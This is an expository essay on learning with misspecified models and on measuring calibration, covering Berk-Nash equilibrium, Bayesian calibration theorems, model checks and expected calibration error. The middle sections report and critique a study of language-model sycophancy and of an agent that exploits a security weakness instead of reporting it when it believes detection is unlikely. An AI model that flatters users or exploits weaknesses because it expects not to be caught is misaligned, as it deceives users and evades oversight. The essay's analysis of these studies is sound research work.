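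The only equilibrium is a mix of the two prices in which the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best-fitting line then has α = 40 and β = 10/3, and predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price. The monopolist switches whenever the accumulated evidence favours the other price, rather than randomising deliberately. Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of periods at the higher price converges to 1/36, even though the price never converges.

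This agent keeps trying both of its options and stays wrong about both. Whenever it charges 10, it expects to sell 6.7 units and sells 2. Because it believes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, its surprise in each of these periods is about 16 bits higher than it would be under a correct model. Its revenue forecast is still right on average, because the value of β that minimises K is the one that makes forecast revenue equal average actual revenue. Actual revenue is 68 in 35 of every 36 periods and 20 in the other, which averages 66.7. An auditor who compared only the forecast with average actual revenue would not detect the agent's errors.

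For agents like this one, Esponda and Pouzo define a looser concept, *Berk-Nash rationalizability*. The procedure starts with all the available actions and deletes each action that isn't optimal under any belief that best fits the data from a mix of the remaining actions. It repeats this step until there are none left to delete. The actions that remain are rationalizable, and they include any action that a Bayesian agent keeps returning to. Both of the monopolist's prices are rationalizable, although neither is an equilibrium on its own. If only one action remains, the agent is certain to settle on it.

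The limits on α and β are rather artificial. Esponda and Pouzo give a more natural example, in which an instructor overlooks regression to the mean. A student performs, the instructor praises or criticises, and the student performs again. The two performances are independent and the feedback has no effect, but the instructor believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback, plus noise. She tends to praise good performances and criticise bad ones, and the next performance is usually closer to average, so she concludes that praise does harm and criticism helps. She starts to criticise some above-average performances, and only concern for her reputation as an honest judge keeps her from criticising more of them.

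Suppose performances have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the penalty for dishonest feedback is twice the performance's distance from average. She ends up criticising 81% of performances. She believes that criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and that praise lowers it by 1.43. Her forecasts are right on average after both criticism and praise, but wrong for almost every individual performance. When a student scores 2, she gives praise and expects 0.57 next time, though the true average is 0.

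An agent with a false model can still act optimally. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers under a progressive tax who wrongly believe the marginal rate is the same at every income. One thinks tax is a fixed percentage of income. She learns the average rate, takes it for the marginal rate, and works too much. The other allows for a constant added to the percentage. If the random part of her income is normally distributed, she learns the correct average marginal rate at her actual income and works the right amount.

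In all these examples, an action affects what the agent sees but not the problem it faces next. Most agents of practical interest also change their surroundings, as a saver does by spending. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, extend the definition to such cases by requiring that the agent encounter each state of the world as often as its own behaviour brings that state about. The link between equilibrium and long-run behaviour is weaker here. They establish it when the agent believes that the current state has no effect on the next one, when the data determine a unique belief about every action, or when the agent keeps visiting every state. If none of these conditions holds, a fixed belief may fail to describe the long run even if the agent's model is correct, as they show by example.

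### A one-parameter model of flattery

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, mainly to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback by rewarding answers that raters approve of or that a second network trained to imitate raters scores highly. Raters often like agreement, which is the usual explanation for sycophancy. Xu and colleagues argue that a misspecified model of the raters can keep an agent sycophantic even when raters prefer honesty.

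In their set-up, a user states a false belief and the agent either agrees or corrects it. Raters approve of flattering answers with probability p_S and of honest answers with probability p_H. The agent doesn't know these rates and tries to learn them, but its hypotheses have only one parameter, θ:

- the chance of approval for a flattering answer is θ
- the chance of approval for an honest answer is 1 − θ

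This agent treats agreement and honesty as opposite ends of a single scale, so it cannot represent a user who likes both kinds of answer or neither. Its model class contains the truth only if p_S and p_H add up to 1, as they would if raters always compared one flattering answer with one honest answer and picked the better one. The misspecification matters when raters judge answers one at a time.

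Xu and colleagues find the best-fitting θ by setting the derivative of K to zero, but a shortcut gives the same result. Under any hypothesis in the class, flattery that wins approval and honesty that fails to win it have the same probability, θ. The other two outcomes both have probability 1 − θ. To this agent, then, its whole history amounts to flips of one coin whose chance of heads is θ, and the best-fitting θ is the share of heads. If it flatters a share π of the time, that share is

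θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H)

The agent flatters when θ* is above one half and is honest when θ* is below it.

An agent that always flatters learns θ* = p_S, so it will keep flattering if raters approve of flattery more than half the time. An agent that is always honest learns θ* = 1 − p_H, so it will stay honest if raters approve of honesty more than half the time. Any mixture gives a value in between. The agent is therefore certain to settle on honesty only if raters approve of honest answers more than half the time and flattering answers less than half the time. An agent that knew both rates would choose honesty whenever p_H is larger than p_S.

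Suppose raters approve of 90% of honest answers and 60% of flattering ones. An agent that always flatters learns that θ is 0.6. It correctly expects approval 60% of the time, but thinks honesty would succeed only 40% of the time. Like the worker, it is perfectly calibrated about what it does and badly wrong about the alternative. An agent that starts out honest correctly expects approval 90% of the time, but believes flattery would succeed only 10% of the time.

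A little experimentation doesn't stop the agent from preferring flattery. If it gives honest answers a tenth of the time, θ* falls only to 0.55. It then expects 45% of its honest answers to succeed, although 90% do, so it still prefers flattery. An agent with a separate parameter for each kind of answer would have seen the difference after a few dozen tries. The one-parameter agent comes to prefer honesty only if it flatters less than 80% of the time, since θ* then drops below one half. With these success rates, honesty is the easier of the two equilibria to reach, and whether an agent keeps flattering depends on where it starts.

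If raters approve of both kinds of answer less than half the time, the agent thinks that whichever behaviour it hasn't been using would work better. At approval rates of 0.2 for flattery and 0.4 for honesty, an agent that has been flattering thinks honesty would succeed 80% of the time, and one that has been honest thinks flattery would succeed 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues describe this as a cycle with no equilibrium, meaning that neither action alone is an equilibrium. A mixture of the two is an equilibrium, as it is for the monopolist. In that mixture, the agent flatters a quarter of the time and expects approval for half of its answers but gets it for 35%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

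Xu and colleagues also offer the same mathematics as an account of why language models make things up, with a fluent falsehood in place of flattery and a less polished truth in place of honesty. They propose defining a system as safe if no unsafe action is rationalizable for it. This is a demanding standard. At rates of 0.9 and 0.6, flattery is rationalizable, so the system fails, however unlikely it is to start out flattering more than 80% of the time.

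### Six language models and a grid of approval rates

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. At each step, a model was given a question with a false premise, such as a user's remark that the earth is flat, and chose whether to agree with or correct the user. It then received a score of 1 with probability equal to the approval rate for that choice, and 0 otherwise. Its prompt included instructions to maximise user satisfaction and to check its last ten questions, choices and scores to see what had actually earned rewards. The models' weights never changed, so all learning took place within the prompt.

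The researchers tested a 10 by 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each pair of rates, and measured behaviour over the last ten steps of each run. The results matched the theory's four regions. When honesty was rewarded more than half the time and flattery less than half, the typical rate of flattery was close to zero. When the rates were reversed, the models flattered almost all the time. When both rates were high, runs differed widely, and some models stuck with flattery although honesty would have done well. When both were low, the models switched between honesty and flattery most often. Xu and colleagues conclude that the experiments rule out standard equilibrium models, in which agents understand their environment correctly.

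The data do not support such a strong conclusion. Nobody observed the one-parameter model inside these systems. Xu and colleagues assume that training on human feedback has left language models unable to separate satisfaction from agreement, and they infer this from behaviour that other kinds of agent would also produce. In two of the four regions, almost any agent that learns from reward would settle on the better-rewarded answer. Only the other two regions, where both rates are high or both are low, could distinguish the theory from its rivals.

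Consider an agent with no model of the user at all, which repeats its last choice if that choice scored 1 and switches if it scored 0. The long-run behaviour of this rule is easy to calculate, and it resembles the theory's predictions in every region:

| Approval of honesty / flattery | One-parameter learner | Repeat-if-rewarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | always honest | flatters 10% of the time |
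| 0.1 / 0.9 | always flatters | flatters 90% of the time |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | settles on either | keeps one choice for about ten steps at a stretch |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | never settles | switches on 90% of steps |

In the third row, about four in ten runs of the simple rule would repeat a single choice for the last ten steps and so look like an agent locked into one equilibrium. The prompt's advice to look at what had been rewarded also somewhat encourages such a rule.

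A correctly specified agent could also get stuck. One that estimates the two approval rates separately, starts by assuming that each is about one half, and always picks the answer with the higher estimate may never try honesty if it begins with flattery at an approval rate of 0.6. This would be an ordinary self-confirming equilibrium, and a few forced trials of honesty would end it. With a memory of only ten steps, the same agent could also switch repeatedly when both rates are low, because it forgets how badly the other answer did. Xu and colleagues compare the language models only with an agent that already knows both rates, so their results are evidence against perfect knowledge of the rates but don't rule out a correctly specified model.

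The short memory also makes the experiment a poor test of the theory's long-run claims. At an approval rate of 0.6, ten flattering answers get four or fewer approvals about 17% of the time. A one-parameter learner that saw such a history would switch to honesty, and at an approval rate of 0.9 it would be unlikely to switch back. Over 50 steps it would usually escape the trap the theory describes.

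Researchers could get better evidence by fitting both the theory and the repeat-if-rewarded rule to the grid and comparing them. The theory predicts a sharp change in behaviour where an approval rate crosses one half, whereas the rule predicts a gradual change. Researchers could also ask a model, after a run of successful flattery, how likely the user is to approve of an honest answer. A one-parameter agent should lower that forecast each time its flattery succeeds, but an agent that learns about the two answers separately has no reason to.

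### Deception and fixed beliefs about risk

Xu and colleagues also model an agent that can either report a security weakness for a sure reward of 10 or exploit it, which pays 100 if it works and −100 if someone catches the agent. Exploiting has the higher expected reward only if the risk of detection is below 45%. The agent can learn about this risk, but only within a limited range of hypotheses. If the whole range lies below 45%, the agent will keep exploiting whatever happens, because its estimate of the risk can't exceed the top of the range. If the whole range lies above 45%, it will always report. If the range includes values on both sides, reporting is an equilibrium, but exploiting remains rationalizable when the true risk is above 45%.

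In the experiment, the six language models played this game with detection risks from 0 to 100%, and they behaved largely as predicted. Models with the optimistic range kept exploiting almost every time, even when detection was certain. But the researchers had set these ranges through prompts. For the optimistic range, they told the model that it put the risk below 10% and added, "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that follows this instruction will ignore its failures whether or not it has anything like a restricted hypothesis class, so the result is weak evidence about the beliefs that language models form for themselves.

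Xu and colleagues recommend building AI systems that cannot represent a risk low enough to justify deception. This works in their model, but the risk below which deception is justified depends on the stakes. Raising the prize for a successful exploit from 100 to 1,000 raises that threshold from 45% to 90%, so an agent that can't represent a risk below 50% is no longer safe. An agent that can't represent a risk above 10%, when the true risk is 90%, incurs about 2.5 bits of extra surprise per attempt, which is evidence that its beliefs are wrong. But an agent that can't represent a risk below 90% never makes the attempt, so it observes nothing to contradict its belief, even if the true risk is zero.

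## Can an agent tell from the inside that its model is wrong?

An agent that judges its model by the model's own probabilities will usually conclude that the model is fine. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so any error they all share cancels out. Even the learner that swings forever between 0.25 and 0.75 will, at most moments, have a posterior just like that of a learner that has found the truth. An agent can notice the difference only by checking its record of predictions in some way that Bayes' rule does not require.

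### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day, learns whether it rained, and uses everything learned so far in the next forecast. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all the forecasts follow from a single probability distribution over everything that might happen. An examiner tests the forecaster on selected days, such as every day with a forecast near 30% or every day after a wet one. The examiner may use the forecasts and past weather to choose, but must decide whether to include each day before seeing whether it rains. Dawid proves that the forecaster assigns probability 1 to passing the test, meaning that if it continues forever, the difference between the share of test days with rain and the average forecast for those days will shrink to zero.

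The proof uses only the forecaster's own distribution and assumes nothing about the real weather. Each day's error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus the forecast. The forecast is the expected value given the past, so under that distribution the error averages zero whatever happened before. The errors therefore add up like winnings from a series of fair bets. Their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of days, so the average error approaches zero.

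Suppose the forecaster also gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of temperatures turn out higher. If its hypotheses allow for a warming climate, it has already raised its medians, and 80% of temperatures exceeded them despite all the learning its distribution permits. Under that distribution, whether each day's temperature exceeded the median was still an independent flip of a fair coin. The forecaster therefore has to treat the record as extraordinary bad luck and give tomorrow's temperature a 50% chance of exceeding the median. This result depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, note that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes along the way expects to be calibrated only under further conditions.

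Dawid found this certainty hard to accept, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated and know it. He concluded that a forecaster should treat its own distribution as tentatively as it would someone else's statistical system, and modify or replace it after a bad enough record. Changing the distribution this way breaks coherence, and Dawid admitted that it is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts. Joseph Kadane objected in a published comment that the distribution already specifies a response to every possible record, so it is unclear why any record should prompt a different response.

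Kadane's objection is strong if the distribution covers every possibility. Dawid's advice seems better for an agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth. Dawid also shows that, under mild conditions, a forecaster whose hypothesis class contains the truth will become calibrated on any test of this kind. Persistent miscalibration is therefore evidence that the truth is outside the class.

### Calibration without knowledge

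Dawid left open whether some distribution might be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none is. The proof uses weather that depends on the forecast. For example, the true chance of rain is 80% whenever the forecaster says 30%, and 30% whenever it says 70%. The true chance always differs from the forecast, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it uses repeatedly. People who read a forecast and act against it might behave like this, though real weather does not.

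In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who chooses each forecast partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the process that generates the outcomes.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature over a fixed number of days. The forecaster tries to minimise calibration error and Nature tries to maximise it. If Nature must first announce how it will choose the weather, including any randomness, the forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day, round it to a value on a fixed list, and be nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, the order of announcements makes no difference in such a game if both players may randomise, so the forecaster has a random strategy that does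 just as well against every sequence without Nature's announcement. The strategy works only if Nature cannot see the day's random draw before choosing the weather. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* points out that randomising makes no difference if Nature can respond to the probability actually issued.

Tougher tests of the same kind don't help much. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that covers any test with a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass the test at least 95% of the time, then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can also pass at least 95% of the time, whatever the weather does.

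These theorems concern forecasters who choose their forecasts in order to pass a test. An agent that reports its model's probabilities unadjusted can still fail, and failing is evidence that the model is wrong. If the agent instead adjusts its forecasts until they pass a particular test, it learns little about its model from passing.

### Comparing surprise with expected surprise

An agent can check its model against actual outcomes by comparing the surprise it gets with the surprise the model predicts. Suppose an agent gives heads a 75% chance, but the coin is fair. Using natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). A head gives this agent 0.288 nats of surprise and a tail gives it 1.386. The agent expects three heads for every tail, so it expects an average of 0.562 nats a flip, but the fair coin gives it an average of 0.837. If its model were right, the average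 over 100 flips would be within about 0.1 nats of 0.562 in roughly 95% of runs, so an excess of 0.275 is nearly six standard deviations. After ten flips, the same excess would be less than two standard deviations, which luck could explain.

A wrong model can also produce too little surprise, or exactly the right amount:

| Model's chance of heads | True chance of heads | Expected surprise (nats) | Actual surprise (nats) |
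|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.673 | 0.612 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The agent in the second row is underconfident, so it should check for too little surprise as well as too much. The test can never help the agent in the last row. Someone who always gives heads a 50% chance gets 0.693 nats of surprise from either heads or tails, so the total is the same even if the coin never lands on tails. The test also misses the error of the worker who misjudges her ability, because her forecasts are right at the level of effort she settles on.

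An agent can use a *posterior predictive check* to look for other signs that its model is wrong. It fits the model, simulates many datasets from it, and checks whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among the simulated datasets. Dawid cites George Box for a similar view of science, in which researchers build a series of Bayesian models, test each against data, and replace those that fail.

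Suppose a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain, and half of the last 100 days were wet, but the weather came in long spells and changed between wet and dry only 20 times. The average surprise and the number of wet days are both exactly as expected. But if each day independently had a 50% chance of rain, there would be about 50 changes, with a standard deviation of 5, so 20 changes would almost never occur. Counting the changes exposes the error immediately, but the forecaster has to think of doing it.

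A check is especially weak when it tests a feature that the model can adjust to fit the data. A learner that considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 will match the number of heads in almost any sequence of coin flips, because it has fitted its one parameter to that number. Dawid makes a similar point about calibration. This learner passes the ordinary calibration test on nearly any sequence, but a test restricted to flips that follow a head can reveal that the flips depend on each other.

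Another warning sign is a mixture of hypotheses that predicts better than any single one. If the class contains the truth, a method that searches for the best-predicting mixture should end up with nearly all the weight on one hypothesis, so weight that stays divided suggests that the class doesn't contain the truth. An error that all the hypotheses share can still go undetected. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, 2025) shows that an algorithm can detect misspecification automatically in simulations and in a problem from seismology.

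### Betting against the model

An agent can also test its model by simulating bets against it based on a rival forecast. Suppose a gambler starts with $1, thinks the coin is fair, and bets at odds set by the model that gives heads a 75% chance. Each flip multiplies the gambler's wealth by the gambler's probability for the result divided by the model's. Heads multiplies it by 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, and tails by 0.5/0.25, or two.

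If the model is right, the average multiplier is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, so the bets are fair. The chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most one in 20. Statisticians call this wealth an *e-value*. A large e-value is evidence against the model, because the wealth would rarely grow so large if the model were right.

If the coin is in fact fair, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth grows by an average of 0.144 nats a flip, which is the KL divergence of the model from the truth. Reaching $20 takes about 3 nats, or about 21 flips at the average rate, although individual runs vary widely. The agent can check the gambler's wealth after every flip and stop whenever it likes, whereas checking an ordinary significance test this way and stopping at the first significant result would eventually reject even a true model.

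Whether a gambler makes money betting against a model depends on the gambler's beliefs too. On a fair coin, a gambler who gives heads a 90% chance would lose money on average to a model that gives it 75%, because the gambler's estimate is even further from the true 50%. The gambler's loss is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

The agent doesn't have to guess the right rival in advance, because the gambler can learn. A gambler that starts by treating every probability of heads as equally likely reaches $20 after about 32 flips if heads and tails come up equally often. If the coin is biased, this gambler would also make money against the agent that always gives heads 50%. To make money against a forecaster who ignores spells of wet weather, it would need to learn separate probabilities for days after wet days and days after dry days.

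### When to switch to a rival

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that acts on one model while comparing it with an alternative. The agent tracks the *Bayes factor*, the probability the alternative gave to all the data so far divided by the probability the current model gave. It switches to the alternative when this ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, and may later switch back. A model *persists* if the agent has some chance of eventually settling on it for good.

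This agent can keep a false model for ever, even when the alternative is true and the data are unlimited. For this to happen, the false model must lead to behaviour under which its predictions are exactly right, as the worker's are at her settled effort, so that no rival can fit the data better in the long run. The behaviour must also be stable, meaning that an agent using only this model has some chance of eventually sticking to that behaviour.

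Early bad luck could still cause a switch, so a model persists against every possible rival only if the agent's prior is also concentrated enough. Ba proves that the parameter values supporting the stable behaviour must have a prior probability greater than 1 divided by the threshold. The betting argument explains why. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the worker, already at her settled effort, gives a prior probability of 10% to the return that makes her forecasts correct. Her model then gives the data at least a tenth of their true probability. A rival can give the data 20 times the probability her model does only if it gives them at least twice their true probability, and the chance of this ever happening is at most one half. She therefore has at least an even chance of never switching, as long as she keeps to that effort.

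The monopolist with two prices would be easier to correct. Each time it charges the higher price, the evidence for a correct rival model grows by about 16 bits on average, or odds of roughly 65,000 to 1. Ba shows that no threshold lets the monopolist's kind of model last against every rival, because the evidence against it keeps growing. An imperfectly accurate model can last only if the agent limits itself to certain kinds of alternative, such as other straight-line demand curves.

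A low threshold for switching models makes it easier for an agent to leave a false model, but also easier to abandon a true one after some unlucky data and get stuck with a false alternative. A simple false model can be more durable than the true one, because it has fewer parameter values and so may give more prior weight to the ones that fit. In Ba's model of a person choosing a level of effort, overconfidence about ability can persist against any rival model, but for a wide range of parameters underconfidence cannot.

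### Beliefs that move in a predictable direction

The tests so far need outcomes, but the way an agent's beliefs change may also reveal a fault. If you expect tomorrow's news to make you more confident, you should already be more confident today. A Bayesian's expected future belief therefore equals its current belief. This is called the *martingale property*.

A learner has two hypotheses about a coin, one that it lands heads with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75. If the learner gives the second a weight of 0.9, it expects heads with probability 0.7. If that probability is right, the weight after the next flip averages exactly 0.9, but if the coin is fair, it averages only 0.86. The learner's own probabilities always imply that the weight will stay the same on average, but this holds in reality only if those probabilities are right.

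He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test language models. They compare the belief that a model expresses before and after a stretch of reasoning and fit a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves, on average, 6 percentage points further up than one that starts at 20%.

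He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

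On the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. The measure may therefore be useful where nobody knows the right answer, although the correlation doesn't show that entrenchment caused the errors. The researchers didn't establish the same link for paper decisions, which are rather noisy.

Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o happens to rate a starting belief too high, the belief will tend to appear to fall later, which lowers the score. A more serious possibility is that models begin with tentative language and end with a firm conclusion, so a reader sees growing confidence even if the belief hasn't changed. The score also misses some violations, since a model that raised every belief by 10 points would score zero.

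An agent can have a genuinely positive Martingale Score without breaking Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent's starting beliefs are calibrated, and it receives reports that are right 90% of the time but treats them as right only 70% of the time. After one report, beliefs that started at 80% average 83%, and those that started at 20% average 17%. This gives a score of about 0.11, close to the scores of the language models on contested opinions. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that a Bayesian with a wrong model of its signals can drift towards what it already believes, away from it, or always in the same direction.

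Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a test that rules out this explanation. They gave language models a series of coin flips, such as 50, and had them generate further flips one at a time, adding each one to the prompt. If a learner treats the flips as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, its average prediction for the hundredth generated flip must equal its prediction for the first. This holds however wrong its model of the coin is, because the generated flips come from its own probabilities.

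Most of the models roughly passed when they generated 25 coin flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. On invented patient records written in words, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

A language model that generates text one token at a time defines a probability for every possible sequence, so its predictions always follow from a single distribution. It is safer to draw the narrower conclusion that the order of the data matters under this distribution, perhaps because the model allows for a change of subject partway through. The models were also small or are now several generations old. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues (2025) reported the more favourable result that language models with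 a biased starting belief about a coin could update as a Bayesian would after seeing enough flips.

### When any change of belief could be Bayesian

He et al. call the martingale property the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality and cite Pooya Molavi. But in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021), Molavi shows that Bayesians must satisfy this property in practice only if they have correct beliefs about how often each signal arrives. Without that condition, almost any pattern of beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule.

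An agent that starts every question with a belief of 50% and always ends at 90%, whatever it reads, can be a perfect Bayesian with a false model. Suppose its model allows a 44% chance of news that would reduce its belief to zero, but such news never comes. Bayes' rule then takes it to 90% every time. The average final belief it expects is still 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 0%, or about 50%, which matches its starting belief.

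Molavi's proof uses an invented signal of this kind. If there are finitely many possibilities and the agent initially gives each some probability, the method can explain any later beliefs. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) restates the condition in terms of a "grain". It is enough for the prior to be a mixture of the average later belief and some other distribution. The condition excludes some cases where the unknown quantity is unbounded, such as when later beliefs give much more weight to extreme values than the prior did.

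Molavi's observer sees the agents' beliefs but not what they expected to learn, which an agent could record for itself. If the questions are independent, then under the agent's model the chance that the bad news fails to arrive on 20 questions in a row is only about 1 in 130,000, so a simple check on its signals would show that the model is false.

An outside observer can learn more by asking the agent to forecast its own beliefs, an approach Molavi attributes to Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser. The observer asks an agent whose current belief is 50% what it expects its belief to be, on average, after it reads the evidence. If it answers 50% but keeps ending at 90%, it may be following Bayes' rule with a false model. If it answers 90%, no model can make its beliefs consistent with Bayes' rule.

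## How is calibration measured?

To measure an agent's calibration, you need the probability it gave for each event and a 1 or 0 for whether the event happened. For a language model answering questions, the event is usually that its answer is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most benchmarks already supply both numbers. But they found no calibration scores in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

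A *reliability diagram* plots the fraction of events that happened against the forecast probability, so a perfectly calibrated agent's points all lie on the diagonal. Suppose an agent gives five events a probability of 0.8, and three happen. It gives five others a probability of 0.2, and one happens. Its point at 0.2 is on the diagonal, but its point at 0.8 is below it, because only 60% of those events happened. If the forecasts are a model's confidence in its own answers, points below the diagonal show overconfidence and points above it show underconfidence. When forecasts take many different values, people usually sort them into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and plot one point for each bin.

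### The Brier score and its parts

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Among the 0.8 forecasts, the three events that happened add 0.04 each and the two that didn't add 0.64 each. Among the 0.2 forecasts, the one event that happened adds 0.64 and the four that didn't add 0.04 each. The total over the ten forecasts is 2.2, so the Brier score is 0.22.

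The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when r = p. Log loss, the average surprise, is also proper. The plain absolute difference is not. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying 0.7 and only 0.30 from saying 1, so it does better by exaggerating.

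The Brier score can be split into three parts. Take all the forecasts with the same value f, and let o be the fraction of those events that happened. Since the outcomes y in this group average o, their average squared distance from f is

average of (f − y)² = (f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. The variance of all the outcomes together is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the overall fraction of events that happened. It equals the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around ō. Substituting this gives

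Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

where the averages are over all forecasts. The terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is larger when the agent sorts events into groups that happen at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events.

For the ten forecasts, ō is 0.4. Reliability is half of 0.2², or 0.02. Resolution is 0.04, because both groups' frequencies are 0.2 away from 0.4. Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. An agent that said 0.4 every time would be perfectly calibrated on these events, but would have no resolution and a worse score of 0.24. The Brier score is therefore a good overall measure of forecasts, but you can't tell from it alone how well calibrated they are.

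### Expected calibration error and its faults

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration alone. You sort the forecasts into bins, find the gap between the average forecast and the fraction of events that happened in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = the sum over all bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − fraction that happened|

The ten forecasts have an ECE of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. ECE is popular partly because it is easy to interpret, in this case as an average error of 10 percentage points, but it can be badly misleading.

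Chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated agent an ECE above zero. If you flip a fair coin ten times, you get exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time, so an agent that correctly says 0.5 each time has an ECE of 0.12 on average. After 1,000 flips, the average is 0.013. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. If 0.8 and 0.2 were exactly the right probabilities for the ten events above, the agent's ECE would average 0.13, so its actual ECE of 0.10 is no evidence of miscalibration.

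ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts change only slightly. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. An agent that can't tell them apart and always forecasts 0.5 has an ECE of 0. If it instead forecasts 0.49 when the event will happen and 0.51 when it won't, its ECE is 0.51, because the events given 0.49 always happen and those given 0.51 never do. If the two forecasts are swapped, so that the likelier event gets the higher number, ECE is still 0.49.

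The Brier score rises only from 0.25 to 0.26 when the numbers are the wrong way round. Reliability rises from 0 to 0.26, but resolution also rises from 0 to 0.25, and the Brier score subtracts resolution from reliability. ECE has no resolution term to offset the increase.

These figures assume that 0.49 and 0.51 are in different bins. Ten equal bins separate them because there is a boundary at 0.5. With nine or eleven bins, both fall in the middle bin, their errors cancel, and ECE is 0. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses a similar example to show that binned ECE can switch between zero and nearly one half as the number of bins alternates between odd and even.

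Binning can therefore hide calibration errors, and chance variation in a limited sample tends to produce apparent ones. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) separates the two effects and proves that limited data alone raises ECE on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE, which combines both effects, could be above or below the true error in a finite sample, and that adding bins did not always improve the estimate.

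Calibration error is hard to estimate even without bins. If every forecast has a different value, there is only one outcome for each value, which is little evidence of how often such events happen. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can reliably estimate the squared version of unbinned ECE from a finite sample without further assumptions.

### How far the forecasts are from calibrated ones

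*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines the *distance from calibration* as the smallest average change to an agent's forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. For an agent that says 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is 0.01, because moving each forecast by 0.01 could make it perfectly calibrated. For the ten forecasts, it is 0.10, because they average 0.5 and calibrated forecasts would have to average 0.4.

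The record of forecasts and outcomes may not be enough to work out this distance. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, an agent says 37.5% half the time and 62.5% the other half, and the event happens half the time after either forecast. If the cases within each group are all alike, the only calibrated forecast is 50% every time, so the distance is 0.125.

But perhaps a fifth of the cases in each group are special. In the lower group, the event always happens in the special cases and happens 37.5% of the time in the rest. In the upper group, it never happens in the special cases and happens 62.5% of the time in the rest. The agent could then become calibrated by changing only its forecasts for the special cases to 50%, an average change of 0.025 across all cases. The record of forecasts and outcomes looks the same whether or not these special cases exist.

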